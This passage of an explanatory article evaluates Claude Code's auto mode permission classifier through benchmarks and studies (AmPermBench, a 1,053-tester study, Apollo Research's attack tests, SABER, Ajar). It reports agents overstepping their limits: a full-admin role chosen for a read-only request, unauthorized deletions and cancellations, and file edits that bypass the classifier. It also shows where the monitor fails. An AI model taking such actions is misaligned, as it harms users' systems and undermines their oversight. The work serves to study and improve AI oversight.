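In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misread the user's consent, as with the request to "Clean up the PR". Sometimes it relied instead on the user's earlier approval of a similar action, but approval to delete one test database doesn't extend to the next.

A permission rule can't make this mistake because consent isn't one of its inputs. A rule for `git push --force *` treats every matching command the same way. The classifier can allow a force push that the user requested and block one that the user didn't, but only if it interprets the request correctly.

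Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is presumably partly because people often give permission in general terms. Someone who asks an agent to get a rebased branch ready to merge may well expect it to force-push. A classifier that required users to name each action explicitly would block many actions they wanted.

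Sometimes the user's request and the command are enough to show that Claude is exceeding what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only billing access and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught this before Claude granted the access.

A user can approve a specific command by mistake. Grigorev agreed to `terraform destroy` because he believed it would delete the duplicates. If he had typed that instruction in auto mode, the classifier might have treated it as explicit intent and allowed the command. It wouldn't have received the contents of the state file, which listed production resources.

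### AmPermBench: 128 ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well auto mode distinguishes actions the user has authorized from those the user hasn't. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old git branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files.

The requests vary in how direct they are, how many targets they could match, and whether the environment is low-impact or high-impact. One is an instruction to cancel `job-dev-4812-a`, while a vaguer one is only a remark that a stale job "could use attention". For each request, fixed rules determine which targets the agent may change, based on the ticket number, owner and environment. The agent might be allowed to cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`.

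In April 2026 the researchers ran these requests through Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model, in isolated containers with simulated command-line tools. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| Task | Unauthorized, blocked | Unauthorized, allowed | Authorized, allowed | Authorized, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 | 17 | 51 | 6 |
| Delete stored files | 6 | 78 | 3 | 1 |
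| Delete branches | 5 | 17 | 8 | 2 |
| Restart services | 1 | 3 | 27 | 13 |
| All tasks | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorized actions (a false-negative rate of 81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorized ones (a false-positive rate of 19.8%). A Claude Opus model used the fixed rules to label each action as authorized or unauthorized. A person checked 50 of those labels and agreed with 44.

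The classifier never received 93 of the 253 actions because they were file edits inside the project. Of these, 51 were unauthorized, nearly all of them in the task of deleting stored files. The agent edited `objects.json`, where the simulation listed its stored objects, because it couldn't find the expected command-line tool, not because it was trying to avoid review.

This gap may matter less outside the benchmark. Removing a line from a local file doesn't normally delete anything from cloud storage, and a command that deleted cloud data would reach the classifier. But some edits take effect elsewhere, as when a deployment system automatically applies a changed Terraform configuration. If the system deletes a database as a result, restoring the file from version control won't bring the database back.

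The classifier also did poorly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorized ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorized ones (31.9%). These error rates add up to about 102%, close to the 100% expected if it had blocked actions without regard to authorization. The commands weren't identical, so the error bound in the previous section doesn't strictly apply. But a command to cancel `job-dev-4812-s` looks much like one to cancel `job-dev-4812-a`, and the classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's lookups, which may show who owns each job.

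The classifier seems to have responded more to signs of danger than to whether an action was authorized. In the high-impact environments, the false-negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues also suggest that the classifier is more likely to flag commands with several targets. It missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the request named one target and 77.6% when the request was broadest. That evidence is weaker because the mix of tasks changed too. Ji and colleagues state that the confidence intervals don't overlap, but the intervals they give, 83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%, do overlap.

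With auto mode, the agent finished 32.8% of tasks safely, only slightly more than the 29.7% it finished safely with no permission checks.

### Why 81% and 17% measure different things

The benchmark's 81% doesn't refute Anthropic's 17%, because the two figures describe different sets of actions:

| | Anthropic | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the actions | Employees' real sessions | Simulated operations tasks |
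| What counts as a dangerous action | One that an employee refused or somebody later flagged | Any change to a target the request didn't authorize |
| Wording of the requests | Whatever employees happened to write | Varied on purpose, with authorized and forbidden targets that look alike |
| Coverage | The classifier's decisions | All changes, including edits that skip the classifier |

Leaving out the file edits lowers the benchmark's rate to 70.3%, but the other differences remain. AmPermBench is the better guide for a team that tells its agents to clear old jobs from a shared cluster, because that team will often meet cases like those in the benchmark. Someone whose agent mostly fixes bugs in one repository will seldom meet them. Neither rate measures how often an agent proposes a dangerous action. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April.

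### The study with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

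The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

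Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product, and its announcement doesn't list the commands. The testers had no files or customers of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own systems. The study also had no matching set of harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The commands were probably easier for the classifier to catch than real mistakes would be, because their text was clearly dangerous and they replaced whatever the agent had proposed. Real overeager actions tend to look like sensible steps toward the user's goal. The study therefore can't show how either reviewer would handle a command such as `npm run db:push`, whose text doesn't reveal the danger. It is strong evidence that people who answer prompts all day miss even obvious dangers, but much weaker evidence that the classifier is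 better than an attentive person who knows the system.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. All had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones contained a production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

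These are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged more auto mode sessions for minor reasons, auto mode's share would fall even if it prevented nothing. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic had been advising people to review high-stakes infrastructure work themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could damage production. The difference is in the same direction as in the tester study, but this comparison can't show that auto mode caused it.

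A third test gives some evidence that more context helps the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as the state of the git repository and whether it was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic added rules for handling data at the same time, so the extra context may not explain the whole drop. The test also used deliberate attacks, which differ from an agent's ordinary mistakes.

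### Later independent measurements

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published error rates for its current classifier on ordinary coding work. The closest result is from Wu and colleagues, who found about five percentage points less harm on the SABER benchmark with auto mode than with no approver. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode, 44.0% compared with 57.4%, partly because it declined or stopped to ask more often.

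This measurement has several limitations. Of the 682 tasks, 275 contain planted instructions for the agent to find, and only 174 test an agent's own mistakes on a reasonable request. The classifier ran on the same substitute model as in the twins experiment. Auto mode ran inside Claude Code, while the agent with no approver apparently ran in the researchers' own harness, so some of the difference may come from the harness.

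*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests five approval systems, including auto mode, on actions that an agent could have proposed during 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. In one task, the user wants the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The agent needs to change that payment, but it doesn't need to check the account balance or redirect a different payment to a stranger. A system scores worse for each unnecessary action it would allow, with weights ranging from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment.

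This measures how much freedom an approver leaves an agent, including freedom the agent never uses. It isn't a false-negative rate for coding, because an agent may never propose most of these actions and few users would mind an extra balance check. Sharma and colleagues also found that scores changed when they repeated the same questions, which wouldn't happen with a fixed pattern.

### The new default and production changes

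Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic, auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code since version 2.1.283, regardless of plan. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Users can still switch modes, and administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off.

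The change matters most when no one is supervising the agent. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) gives the example of scheduled routines, which can run with every credential connected to an account while a classifier approves their actions instead of a person.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Although people missed most of the dangerous commands in a study, checking two production changes a day is a different task from answering a hundred prompts about tests and builds, and auto mode removes most of those prompts.

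A team can enforce this advice with an ask rule for `terraform apply *`, but the pattern also prompts for changes to a disposable test stack, and it doesn't match `terraform -chdir=live apply`, an ordinary way to run Terraform in another directory. As a second check, the team can describe its protected infrastructure in plain language in the classifier's settings. The classifier should then require the user to name any change to that infrastructure, however the agent writes the command.
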